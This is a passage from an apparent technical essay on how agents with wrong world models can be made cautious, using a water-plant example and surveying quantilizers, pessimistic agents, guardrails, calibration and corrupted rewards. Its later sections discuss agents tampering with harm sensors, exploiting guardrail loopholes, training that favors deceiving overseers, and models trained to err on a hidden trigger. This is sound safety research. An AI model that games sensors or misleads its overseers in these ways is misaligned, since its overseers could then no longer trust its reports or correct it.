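At λ = 0.1 this is about 0.46, and the agent chooses Plan A. The imaginary opponent has cut the dose's chance of working to 0.004, and the penalty for that cut adds 0.456 to the score. At λ = 0.2 any given cut carries twice the penalty, so the opponent lowers the chance only to 0.40. Plan B then scores about 0.82, and the agent doses the city. The agent switches plans at about λ = 0.157, and the designers can't tell from the plant's records which side of that value to be on. They also can't reuse a value of λ from another problem without checking the units.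 If utilities ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, λ would have to be a hundred times larger to have the same effect.

A low λ can make the agent reject the better option. If the world model were right about the dose, an agent with λ = 0.1 would give up 0.29 by choosing Plan A. The same λ applies to every prediction, so the agent would rate the dose at 0.46 whether the figure of 0.99 came from ten thousand trials or from a guess.

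The right λ also depends on how overconfident the world model is, as the ratings of Plan B at different failure probabilities show.

| Chance of failure, according to the world model | Plan B at λ = 0.05 | Plan B at λ = 0.1 | Plan B at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

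With λ = 0.1, the agent rejects a dose if the world model gives it a 99.9 percent chance of being safe, but accepts it if that chance is 99.99 percent. A search through many plans tends to find the ones on which the model is most overconfident, and the penalty is least effective against those plans.

The result also depends on the form of the penalty. With a quadratic distance, the rule becomes expected utility minus variance/(2λ), within the range where improving an outcome never lowers the score. Plan B scores 0.94 at λ = 0.1, and the agent would choose Plan A only if λ were below about 0.017.

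The rule does better when the agent has several models. In the earlier example with world models M and N, 200 routine records favored M by about 1,500 to 1, although N was nearly right about the dose. The penalized rule doesn't weight the models, so the records cannot reduce N's influence while it stays in Q. N gives the dose a 0.05 chance of working, which caps Plan B's score at 0.05, and the agent keeps Plan A however many routine records arrive. But each model the designers add to Q can lower an action's rating and never raise it, so one absurdly pessimistic model can permanently rule out a good plan.

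### Worst cases within an error tolerance

A Markov decision process is a model of an environment in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. A *robust* Markov decision process allows for errors in those chances. The agent chooses the policy π that solves

max_π min_(P∈𝒰) E[Σ_t γ^t r_t | π, P]

where r_t is the reward at time *t*, γ discounts later rewards, and 𝒰 is a set of transition probabilities around the agent's best estimate. If the true probabilities lie in 𝒰, the policy's real expected return is at least the calculated minimum.

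In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) credit this approach to Iyengar (2005) and to Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005). Cohen and Hutter object that it assumes the agent knows the transition probabilities approximately, and with about the same accuracy everywhere. To reach that accuracy, the agent must explore enough to observe every failure state that the robust policy is supposed to avoid.

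The water plant has this problem. If the designers allow an error of 0.05 on every probability, the dose still has a 0.94 chance of working in the worst case, so the agent uses it. They would need a tolerance above 0.29 to prevent this, and the actual error is 0.89. Routine operation can justify a small tolerance for routine actions, but it can't establish the right tolerance for a dose that nobody has tried. A tolerance wide enough for the dose would paralyze the agent if it applied to every action. Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments by Gaskett, who found that an older method, which considered only the worst possible return, did more harm than good.

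### A pessimistic agent that asks a mentor

Cohen and Hutter let the agent's own beliefs determine the set. Their agent ranks its world models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β. It then follows

π^β = argmax_π min_(ν∈M^β) V_ν^π

where M^β is the selected set and V_ν^π is the expected discounted reward of policy π in world model ν. With β = 0.95, the agent acts on the worst case among models that cover 95 percent of its beliefs.

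Such an agent avoids novelty and would learn little on its own, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and estimates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. If this value exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking for help approaches zero over time, but they set no limit on how long this takes.

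Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before, provided a program of limited complexity could recognize it. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ))

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true world μ. To see where c_E comes from, take a second world, μ_E, that is identical to μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until E happens, the two worlds predict the same observations, so no evidence can separate them, and μ_E keeps a fixed fraction c_E of the weight of μ. If β is high enough, μ_E is always in the set. The agent then expects nothing from any plan that causes E, and either chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

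Designers don't have to know that E is bad, or even be able to describe it. In the water plant, E could be the first use of an untested chemical in the main supply. But the bound requires a very high β. Suppose the true world has a prior weight of 0.01 and its disastrous twin has a thousandth of that. To be 95 percent sure by this bound that the agent never causes E, the designers need a β of at least 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor would raise the weight of the true world. At a weight of 0.5, the required β drops to 0.999975.

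The theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's models. That assumption fails in the example with M and N, where N has a weight of about 0.00065 after 200 routine records. An agent with β = 0.999 considers only M and doses the city. With β = 0.9995 it also considers N and chooses Plan A, but after another 200 records it drops N and doses the city too.

Suppose, however, that the designers also include a twin of M, with a thousandth of M's weight, in which the first dose brings zero reward forever. M and its twin agree about everything in the records, so the records never change the ratio of their weights. An agent with β = 0.9995 keeps the twin in its set and so does not dose the city, although none of its models is true. An agent that averaged over the same models would give the twin about a thousandth of the weight and dose the city. Cohen and Hutter note that the theorem extends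 to any class of models that contains such a twin for each of its members.

The agent can do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 1/2, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time. But a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids all unprecedented events, including the use of a harmless chemical that would have served the city better. The agent also relies on the mentor, because the theorem does not cover what happens when the mentor chooses the action. No one can run the agent as defined, except with very simple classes of models.

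### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Infra-Bayesianism is a more ambitious attempt to rebuild Bayesian learning for agents whose hypotheses may all be false. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Vanessa, presents it as a solution to misspecified priors. The forum writer adamShimi, who gives their names as Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy, describes it as the groundwork for a theory of reinforcement learning when the truth is not among the hypotheses.

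In the simplest version, a hypothesis is a set K of probability distributions. It can make definite claims about one part of the world and none about the rest. For example, it might state that every even-numbered digit in a sequence comes from a fair coin and leave the odd-numbered digits entirely open. The agent has a prior weight ζ_i for each hypothesis K_i and rates a policy by

Σ_i ζ_i min_(p∈K_i) E_p[u(π)]

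The agent averages over hypotheses, as a Bayesian does, but assumes the worst about whatever each hypothesis leaves open. If the true world satisfies a hypothesis K_i, the policy's real expected utility is at least its minimum over the worlds K_i allows. If the family of hypotheses is learnable, the agent eventually does about as well as the best minimum any policy could guarantee. This assumes that at least one of the partial descriptions is true, which is much weaker than assuming that the agent has one true model of everything.

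This weakens the common complaint that worst-case reasoning would have people plan around having a stroke in the next few seconds. A hypothesis can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and an agent that learns this hypothesis will plan accordingly. Hypotheses under which every action leads to the same disaster give every plan the same score, so they don't affect the choice.

For the water plant, the designers could write a hypothesis that routine adjustments work 90 percent of the time and leave open whether the dose works. This improves on the earlier attempt to reserve some weight for "none of these", because the dose gets its worst-case value of zero and nobody has to invent a probability that it works. But this hypothesis and M predict the routine records equally well, so the records can't shift weight from one to the other. If the open hypothesis starts with 5 percent of the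 weight and M and N share the rest equally, its share rises to about 9.5 percent as N's weight approaches zero. Plan B then scores 0.86 under the first value hypothesis, and the agent doses the city. It would choose Plan A only if the open hypothesis had more than about 26 percent of the weight. So the designers no longer need a complete true model, but they still have to give the true partial description enough weight.

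### A bound on the probability of harm

Designers can let the agent pursue its goal but block actions that might cause serious harm, instead of making it pessimistic about everything. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive a test for when to block an action. They assume that one of the agent's theories of the world is right, but not that anyone knows which. Following the majority of theories can go wrong if the right one is in the minority, but the highest harm estimate from any theory is never below the right theory's estimate.

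Since some theories are far more plausible than others, the test uses only those with enough weight. Rank the theories by posterior weight. A theory belongs to the set I^α if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. Let δ be the chance of failure the designers will accept, and let P(i*) be the prior weight of the true theory. If α is less than δP(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action *x*,

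P(harm | x, true theory) ≤ max_(i∈I^α) P(harm | x, theory i)

The guardrail rejects an action if the right-hand side exceeds a threshold. The result holds even when the data depend on the agent's earlier actions.

The designers therefore need to know roughly how much prior weight the true theory has, without knowing which theory it is. The same difficulty arises in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), where a learner copies a demonstrator and selects plausible policies in the same way. The paper recommends setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the demonstrator's policy, and acknowledges that someone will have to estimate this weight.

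Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a small problem. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions whose average rewards depend on an unknown string of ten binary digits. It starts with equal prior weight on all 1,024 possible strings. A reward above a certain level counts as an explosion and ends the episode, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. Each episode lasts at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

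With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values it did about as well as a guardrail that used the ordinary Bayesian average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. A 95 percent guarantee in this problem requires α below about 0.00005, which is so cautious that the agent can do little. The agent's prior included the truth, so the experiment did not test misspecification.

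Bengio and colleagues mention that, for independent observations, their convergence result still holds when the true theory is missing if the closest theories take its place. But in the example with M and N, the closest theory is M, which gives the dose a 0.95 chance of working when the true chance was 0.06, so a bound on the harm that M predicts does not bound the actual harm.

They also consider a faulty record of harm. Under one theory, the record shows real harm; under another, it shows only what the recording device registers. The two theories make the same predictions until the device first fails, so evidence from before then cannot favor either. If α is small enough, both are likely to stay in the set until that point. If the first theory also counts tampering with the device as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. But after the device has failed, the data favor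 the second theory.

One problem Bengio and colleagues leave open is whether an agent proposing actions could learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate. This would be another case of model exploitation, in which the agent exploits the guardrail.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how hard the agent optimizes instead of changing how it rates plans. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the idea. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the need for quantilizers with an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without caring whether it crashes the market.

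The designers start with a *base distribution* of actions that they trust, such as the choices people make in the same job. A q-quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to how often each occurs in the base distribution. Its probability of taking any action is therefore at most 1/q times the base probability. So for any hidden cost C that is never negative,

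E_quantilizer[C] ≤ (1/q) E_base[C]

Suppose the plant's staff would try the new dose in one decision out of a thousand, and the agent's world model ranks it first. Under the first value hypothesis, the dose is worth 0.6 less than Plan A. An agent that maximizes expected value always chooses the dose and loses 0.6. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it one time in ten and loses 0.06 on average, and one with q = 0.1 loses 0.006 on average. The quantilizer's world model has the same error, but the quantilizer uses it only to rank the actions, and the bound holds for any ranking.

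*When to use quantilization* summarizes two further results of Taylor's. The first is that no strategy has a better guarantee for a given *q*, because if a strategy gives some action much more than its base probability, an adversary could place all the hidden cost on that action. The second is that a quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility among strategies that never exceed the base probability of any action by more than a factor *t*. The post adds that a bonus for resembling the base distribution is not a substitute, because an agent that maximizes utility plus such a bonus also tends to settle on one action, which could carry all the hidden cost.

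The guarantee relies on the base distribution causing little hidden harm on average. If people have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 can raise that chance to one in a thousand. The increase also compounds across decisions. If the agent quantilizes each of ten decisions separately with q = 0.1, a disastrous sequence of ten actions can become up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. The agent can avoid this by quantilizing over whole plans, but then it needs a trusted distribution over them.

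*When to use quantilization* also describes when the method isn't worth using. If actions can be much better than expected but not much worse, the agent might as well maximize. If hidden gains and losses can both be enormous, only pure imitation keeps the losses bounded. Quantilizing makes sense between these cases, when doing slightly better than a human demonstrator is enough, the demonstrations avoid most hidden costs, and the best common actions are clearly better than the average one. According to the post, it is still uncertain whether important real tasks meet these conditions.

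In practice, designers usually have to learn the base distribution from examples, which is another source of prediction errors. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines a related method, in which an agent maximizes reward but is penalized for diverging from a learned imitation of human behavior. A Bayesian imitator assigns some probability to strange actions that it cannot confidently rule out, and the optimizer can exploit them. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models of the human assigns it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks for help instead of acting. The problem then becomes, once again, how to choose α.

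### When a minimum is the right rule

As described earlier, Armstrong objects that such rules discard what the designers know about trade-offs by taking a minimum. Suppose the water plant's established treatment deteriorates until it is worth only 0.10. An agent that takes the minimum over M and N still keeps it, because under N the dose has only a 0.05 chance of working. The agent ignores the odds of 1,500 to 1 in favor of M, and if M were right, the city would lose 0.85. In the example as given, M is wrong and the minimum leads to the better choice, but only because N was already in the set.

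The reader's reply about landmines is strongest when someone chooses the unknown quantity in response to the agent. Suppose there are four routes across the field and the enemy has one mine, which explodes half the time when driven over. A driver who always takes the same route faces a risk of up to one half if the enemy learns of the habit. A driver who picks a route at random faces a risk of one eighth wherever the enemy puts the mine. But a driver who maximizes expected value under a fixed probability distribution over the mine's position has no reason to randomize. Like the driver who picks at random, a quantilizer spreads its choices so that hidden dangers can't do too much damage, wherever they are.

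Most errors in a world model are not caused by an adversary. A chemical, for example, does not start corroding pipes because an agent has decided to use it. But the agent's search has a similar effect to an adversary, since it favors plans whose value the model greatly overestimates. A Bayesian with the right prior corrects for this and does not need to judge plans by their minimum value. When the prior is wrong, treating the errors as if an opponent had placed them can be better than trusting an average that ignores how the search found the plan. If the designers know why a type of plan tends to fail, Armstrong is right that they should put this into the prior.

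Some people in the forum debate doubt that the agent needs more than ordinary statistics. One commenter argues that statisticians solved this form of Goodhart's law decades ago, and cites Smith and Winkler. He proposes that the agent estimate its "Knightian" uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that people cannot reliably express as probabilities, and subtract a multiple of it from each plan's score. His rule of thumb is five standard deviations. If a new idea looks promising but uncertain, the agent should find a safe way to investigate it, which reduces both the uncertainty and the penalty.

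The second part of this is sound, and it resembles the sealed-tank trial. But Smith and Winkler's correction moves each estimate toward an average and does not subtract a safety margin. A more serious problem is that the agent has to know its standard deviation. The agent in the earlier example chooses among familiar plans it can score exactly and novel plans whose errors are four times as large as it believes. It thinks its corrected scores for novel plans have a standard deviation of about 0.45, so the rule subtracts about 2.2.

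| Plans of each kind | Best novel plan after subtracting five standard deviations | Best familiar plan | Agent's choice | Actual value of the best novel plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Familiar | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 3.2 | Novel | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5 | 4.9 | Novel | 2.2 |

The margin protects the agent only when the search is small. Statistical methods can correct well for uncertainty that the agent has measured properly, but here the agent has measured its uncertainty incorrectly.

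### Where the error goes

Demski objected that the joint prior, as a mixture of imperfect guesses, is another imperfect guess. The same objection applies to most of these rules. The penalized criterion depends on λ, the robust policy on its tolerance, the pessimistic agent on its models and β, the infra-Bayesian agent on its hypotheses and their weights, and the guardrail on α. In each case the agent still searches for the plan with the best score, or for the best plan that passes a test, so a large enough search can find plans that its precautions misjudge.

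The designers also can't expect to tune the caution exactly. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimization starts to work against the designers' intent, and conclude that general-purpose AI systems need a principled limit on optimization. If they are right that nobody can locate this point in advance, any particular λ or *q* is partly a guess.

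Still, moving the error can make it less harmful. If λ is too high in the water plant, the agent doses the city, as it would if it maximized expected value. If λ is too low, the agent keeps the established treatment and gives up at most 0.3, compared with the 0.6 it loses by using the bad dose. So when a safe option exists and the possible losses are larger than the possible gains, designers can choose a cautious setting without knowing the right one. This advantage disappears if the safe option is failing, and a pessimistic agent might then keep that option because every alternative is untried.

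Quantilizers are less vulnerable to this objection than the other rules, because their guarantee requires a base distribution that is safe on average, not an accurate world model. People can sometimes use records of what the staff did and what happened afterwards to check whether the distribution is safe, but no such records exist for a chemical that nobody has used. A quantilizer also gives up most of the benefit of a wide search. If people would try the best plan only once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose it at most once in ten thousand.

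## The view that evidence will correct the errors, and the problem of wrong sensors

The cautious rules all depend on something the designers choose before the agent acts. Another view is that the starting beliefs matter less, because the agent can find its mistakes as it goes. It can compare its predictions with what happens, ask people when it is unsure, and try a plan on a small scale before committing to it, as in the sealed-tank trial of the new dose. Engineers usually deal with bad models this way. It works best when a mistake does little harm and is easy to see, but errors in a world model can be both harmful and hard to see.

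### Correcting predictions from their track record

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski gives an example of what calibration adds to Bayes' rule. Suppose the plans an agent rates above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. If the agent is a calibrated learner, it notices the pattern and lowers those ratings to 0.5. It will then probably choose a plan rated about 0.989, which the correction does not affect.

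The learner compares its ratings with results and removes any bias that depends on the size of the rating. It needs no explanation of why its highest ratings are wrong, so the method can work even if all the agent's hypotheses are false. Demski points out that such a rule is hard to write as a hypothesis about the world, because it concerns the agent's own estimates.

A commenter asked why an overestimate matters if the plan with the highest score is still the best one. Demski replied that a correction can change the ranking, as it does in the example. Even a correction that preserves the ranking can matter earlier, such as when an agent that tends to overrate the options in a category decides whether to give something up to keep them open.

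Calibration would help the agent with world models M and N. The agent returned to the new dose about once for every 70 routine adjustments, because the routine records kept restoring its confidence in M. Suppose it also keeps a tally of how often new doses work and, once the tally contains ten cases, uses it instead of its world models. On average, fewer than one of those ten doses will have worked, so the agent almost certainly stops using the dose, and further routine adjustments can't make it start again. This would happen even if M and N were both false.

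But the agent has to tally the doses separately. If it pools them with the routine adjustments, about 89 percent of the actions succeed, while it predicts success with an average probability of roughly 83 percent. Its predictions are that low because each failed dose reduces its confidence in M, the model that is right about routine adjustments. By this measure the agent is slightly too cautious. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which predictions to group together.

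Calibration also comes late, after the ten doses in the tally have gone into the city's water. Demski says that calibrated learning deals fairly well with regressional Goodhart but not with extremal Goodhart, because the learner becomes accurate only eventually, and extreme cases it has rarely met remain a concern. The commenter had hoped for a system that recognizes an unfamiliar case, becomes very unsure about it and asks its overseer. Demski treats this as a separate property, "knows-what-it-knows" learning, in which the learner makes no claim until it has enough evidence.

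### Comparing the predicted gain with the possible error

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, a paper still under review, propose a test that an agent can apply to each decision. The agent has a reference policy that it would follow anyway and a candidate policy that its world model favors. Let S be the estimated gain from switching to the candidate, B a bound on the world model's error about that gain, and ξ a bound on the error that comes from estimating the gain with a limited number of simulated runs. The agent switches only if

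S − B − ξ > 0

If S is greater than ξ but not greater than B + ξ, the candidate is promising but unproven, and the agent gathers evidence about it. The test concerns a single decision because a world model's general accuracy does not determine whether to trust it for that decision. A tiny error can reverse the order of two nearly equal plans, and a large error is harmless if no decision depends on it. Zhu and colleagues prove that if B and ξ actually bound the errors, an agent that applies the test at every step does at least as well on average as its reference policy.

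In the water plant, under the first value hypothesis, the dose has a predicted gain of 0.29 over Plan A. The world model overrates the dose by 0.89, so any valid B would be at least 0.89 and the agent would keep Plan A. But it is hard to obtain a valid bound for a dose that nobody has tried.

The agent could try every action in every state many times and use the results to limit how far its world model can be from the truth. For a plant with three states (untreated, clean and dirty water) and two actions, Zhu and colleagues' formula requires nearly 200 trials of each action in each state, at 95 percent confidence, before the agent could adopt a dose that works exactly as predicted. The agent with the joint prior learned a lot from one sealed-tank trial, but only because its two world models specified in advance what success and failure would mean. The certificate does not rely on a list of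 possible world models. The number of trials it requires grows with the inverse square of the gain, so halving the gain quadruples the number. However, the agent can reuse the evidence. In one simulation, a single audit of 664 trials served 200 later comparisons, which would have taken 350,400 trials if each had needed its own test.

A less demanding method uses labelled cases, in which the agent can compare the predicted gain with the actual one. It sets B so that the error exceeds B in at most a fraction α of new cases, provided that these come from the same source as the labelled ones. That condition fails if the labelled cases are a plant's routine adjustments and the new case is a new chemical. The method also limits how often harmful switches occur among all proposals, but Zhu and colleagues note that it does not guarantee the same rate among the proposals that pass. If the limit is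 5 percent and the agent accepts one proposal in twenty, every accepted proposal could be harmful without breaking the guarantee. The search for the best plan adds to this risk because it favors plans whose gain the world model overestimates.

In tests on small simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions, the gate reduced harmful uses of the world model from 5.10 percent to 0.30 percent over 11,520 requests. In another test, three agents were allowed the same amount of real experience. The agent without a gate made 44 harmful updates. The agent whose gate spread its checks evenly made 10, and the agent whose gate directed its checks at undecided comparisons made 4. Zhu and colleagues report that directed checking was not better in every setting, and that the strictest certificate could approve nothing when evidence was scarce.

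They also tried the gate on language models that use software tools. The model writes a function call, and a separate world model, Qwen-AgentWorld, proposes a revision and predicts its consequences. A rule then decides whether to accept the revision. Three of the competing rules each use one signal: the world model's confidence, the agreement among its repeated outputs, or a score for the risk of bad consequences, which the "pessimistic" rule compares with a fixed limit. The table gives the percentage of tasks that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, completed on three benchmarks.

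| Rule for accepting revisions | BFCL v4 | API-Bank | NexusRaven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never accept | 69.1 | 65.0 | 56.3 |
| Always accept | 22.5 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
| Confidence | 35.1 | 88.6 | 82.4 |
| Agreement | 46.4 | 97.2 | 96.5 |
| Pessimistic | 41.6 | 94.3 | 90.9 |
| Dual-Frontier gate | 78.1 | 98.6 | 98.1 |

On BFCL v4, a function-calling benchmark, only the gate did better than ignoring the world model. On the other two benchmarks, even accepting every revision beat accepting none, the pessimistic rule raised success above 90 percent, and the agreement rule came within two points of the gate. With another model, Qwen3-8B, accepting every revision was worse than accepting none on all three benchmarks, and the gate led the agreement rule by only 0.7 points on NexusRaven.

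These scores deserve little weight for now. The gate used labels from 20 percent of the requests to set its bound, while the competing rules had fixed thresholds. More seriously, the numbers do not fit the procedure that Zhu and colleagues describe. All the rules choose between the same original call and the same revision. On BFCL v4 with Llama, the confidence rule accepted 99.5 percent of the revisions, so its success rate can differ by at most half a percentage point from the rate for accepting every revision, but the reported difference is 12.6 points. The pessimistic rule in the table is also very different from planning for the worst case among several world models, so its poor score on BFCL v4 is no evidence against that approach.

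### Beliefs that the agent never tests

If an agent relies on a world model and does badly, its designers will want to know whether to fix the model or the way the agent makes decisions. Zhu and colleagues prove that the designers may be unable to tell from the agent's own record, however long it is.

The proof uses an agent with three actions. The first never brings a reward, the second brings a reward of *c* with an unknown probability *p*, and the third always brings that reward. The world model wrongly predicts that all three bring nothing. The agent compares only the first two actions and takes the first if they look equal. So it takes the first action every time and gets nothing, as the model predicted.

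If *p* is 1, a correct world model would have led the agent to the second action and the full reward, so the error in the world model caused the whole loss. If *p* is 0, a correct world model would have made no difference, and the loss is due to the agent's failure to consider the third action. Both cases produce the same record. Zhu and colleagues show that any estimate of how much of the loss is due to the decision rule is wrong by at least c/2 on average for some value of *p*. An estimator that ignores the record and always returns c/2 does equally well. Repeated trials of the second action would reveal *p*, but the agent has no reason to make them.

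In this example the world model is wrong only about actions the agent never tries. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player chooses the best action given certain beliefs, and the feedback from that action can't falsify those beliefs. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a master's thesis by Formenti (2026), traces the idea to Battigalli, who introduced it in 1987 as "conjectural equilibrium", and to Fudenberg and Levine, who developed it independently in 1993. Formenti extends it to players who fear that all their models are wrong and therefore use the criterion of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues. In this framework, more informative feedback shrinks the set of possible equilibria, but greater aversion to uncertainty doesn't consistently do so.

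With working sensors, the beliefs that survive in this way are mostly too pessimistic. Suppose the new dose works 99 times in 100 but the agent believes it works 10 times in 100. The agent keeps Plan A, gives up 0.29 at every decision and never discovers its mistake. If it makes the opposite error, it doses the water and the probe shows the failure. This strongly supports correction by evidence, because the search that picks overrated plans also leads the agent to test them. But a test can do lasting damage. A city that can recover from a day of bad water may not recover from a ruined network of pipes. Small trials reduce this risk only to the extent that they resemble full-scale use, and in the earlier example two in five chemicals that did well in small tests failed at full scale.

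### When two explanations predict the same readings

An overrated plan can also survive being tried, if the agent cannot see that it failed. Suppose the agent has two explanations of what the new dose does. In the first, the dose cleans the water. In the second, it leaves the water dirty and coats the probe, which then reads "clean". The agent gives the first explanation a probability of 95 percent and the second 5 percent. After a reading, Bayes' rule gives

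new odds = old odds × P(reading | clean water) / P(reading | coated probe)

Both explanations predict a clean reading with certainty, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay at 95:5 however many clean readings the agent gets. Under the first value hypothesis, the dose scores 0.95 and Plan A scores 0.7, so the agent keeps dosing. If the probe is coated, the city loses 0.7 each time.

A calibration check shows no problem, because the agent predicts a clean reading every day and gets one. The labelled cases in Dual-Frontier would not help either if the labels came from the same probe. Unlike the agent that never tried its second action, this agent has tried the plan many times.

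The agent needs an observation that the two explanations predict differently. Suppose a laboratory test passes clean water 99 percent of the time and dirty water 5 percent of the time. One failed test moves the odds that the water is clean from 95:5 to 1:5, and the agent goes back to Plan A. If it can test a treated sample before a single decision about the dose, the test is worth about 0.03 to it, and more if it expects to use the dose often. An observation-utility agent, which judges the water itself rather than its future readings, would therefore give up some utility to run the test. But the laboratory has to use a method that the coating does not affect. A second probe of the same make would agree with the first under both explanations, so the odds would not move.

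### Feedback from people who see only part of the situation

Asking people can help decide between the two explanations only if they can judge the water by something other than the probe's display. Operators who rely on the display will approve of the dose under both explanations, so their approval is not evidence for either.

Suppose that the operators send one batch in ten to the laboratory, that the laboratory is always right, and that they object whenever it finds dirty water. The agent does not know which batches they check. The operators are certain to approve a batch if the water is clean, and have a 90 percent chance of approving it if the probe is coated. Each approval therefore multiplies the odds in favor of clean water by 1/0.9, and 44 approvals in a row raise them from 19:1 to about 2,000:1. A single objection would rule out clean water.

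However, the agent has to interpret the approvals correctly. If it assumes that the operators check every batch, it rules out the coated probe after one approval, even though there was a 90 percent chance that nobody had looked. The same mistake occurs in Dragan's restaurant booking example, where the user approved of a reservation without seeing how the assistant obtained it. An accurate model of what people can see prevents this false confidence, but it does not give the agent the information that the people lacked.

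The problem is worse when training rewards a system directly for approval. If the operators see only the display, and coating the probe is easier than cleaning the water, such training favors coating the probe.

### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove how serious this kind of tie can be. In their set-up, each state *s* has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

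observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s))

where C_s is an unknown function that may distort the reward in that state. One of their examples is a house-cleaning robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum.

Suppose first that the true rewards and the distortions could be anything. Every world then has a counterpart in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − r and the distortions change to keep all the observations the same. The agent behaves identically in both worlds, so its average true rewards in the two add up to 1. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, the shortfall compared with an agent that knows which world it is in, and show that any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. For example, the robot might distrust the reward it gets in the shower and bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes could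 be the false one.

They then make the task much easier. Only a few states have distorted rewards (the proof needs just two), the agent can reach any state and stay there, and states with high true rewards are common. The agent also knows that rewards may be distorted, and it uses Bayes' rule to maximize expected true reward. Even so, in some worlds that meet these conditions, its long-run regret per step is 1 − 1/n, where *n* is the number of states that might be distorted. With ten such states, it loses 0.9 out of a possible 1 per step. After exploring, the agent settles in the state with the highest expected true reward given its observations. In these worlds that state is a distorted one, and the agent can't observe anything that would reveal this.

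The result is about the worst world in the class, so it does not contradict the guarantee for a correct joint prior, which is about the average over worlds. But designers who do not know how rare the bad worlds are cannot rely on that guarantee.

Letting the agent learn about a state from elsewhere can solve this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent sees a state's reward only while it is in that state, so no other observation can contradict a false reading. Everitt and colleagues call feedback "decoupled" if the agent can also observe the reward of other states, for example through a person's careful evaluation of a situation or through stories that convey what people value. If at most *q* states give false reports, the agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time, provided that it can observe each state's reward either from at least one state known to be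 reliable or from more than 2*q* states, where a majority vote gives the right answer. In either case, the agent's average regret falls to zero in the long run.

For the water plant, three separate measurements are enough if at most one can be wrong. If the dose coats every probe, *q* is as large as the number of probes and the majority is wrong. A laboratory that the chemical cannot affect would satisfy the other condition. In both cases, the designers need to know something about which sensors can fail together, and they can't learn this from those sensors' readings. Everitt and colleagues think that their assumption suits faulty sensors, but that systematic misjudgement by people probably needs a different analysis.

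They also find that quantilizing can help when decoupled feedback is unavailable, provided that high-reward states far outnumber distorted ones.

### Obtaining what the agent knows

The agent could not tell whether the water was clean or the probe was coated. A capable system might know that the probe is coated while the people who rely on it do not. Getting such a system to reveal what it knows is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) credits Christiano and colleagues with defining in 2021. A solution would protect people from a system that has an accurate world model but gives misleading outputs. It could reveal only a 5 percent doubt in the agent with 95:5 odds, though that might be enough for the operators to send a sample to the laboratory.

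It is hard to train a system to answer questions honestly when the trainers can't check every answer. A system that reports the true state of the water gives the same answers as one that reports what the trainers would conclude, whenever the trainers are right. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study this problem with causal influence diagrams, which represent how an agent's decisions, observations and goals depend on one another. They show that correct feedback can, in some circumstances, give an agent an incentive to answer honestly about things that people cannot observe. But they prove that no training method that uses only feedback on the agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training may still often work, and the theorem does not cover methods that examine the agent's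 internal workings.

There is some evidence that those methods have something to find. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites Azaria and Mitchell, who used a language model's internal activations to predict whether a statement was true even when the model's text was misleading, and Burns and colleagues, who found directions in the activations that track truth and did so without labels. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. Simple classifiers applied to the models' middle layers could often still recover the correct answer.

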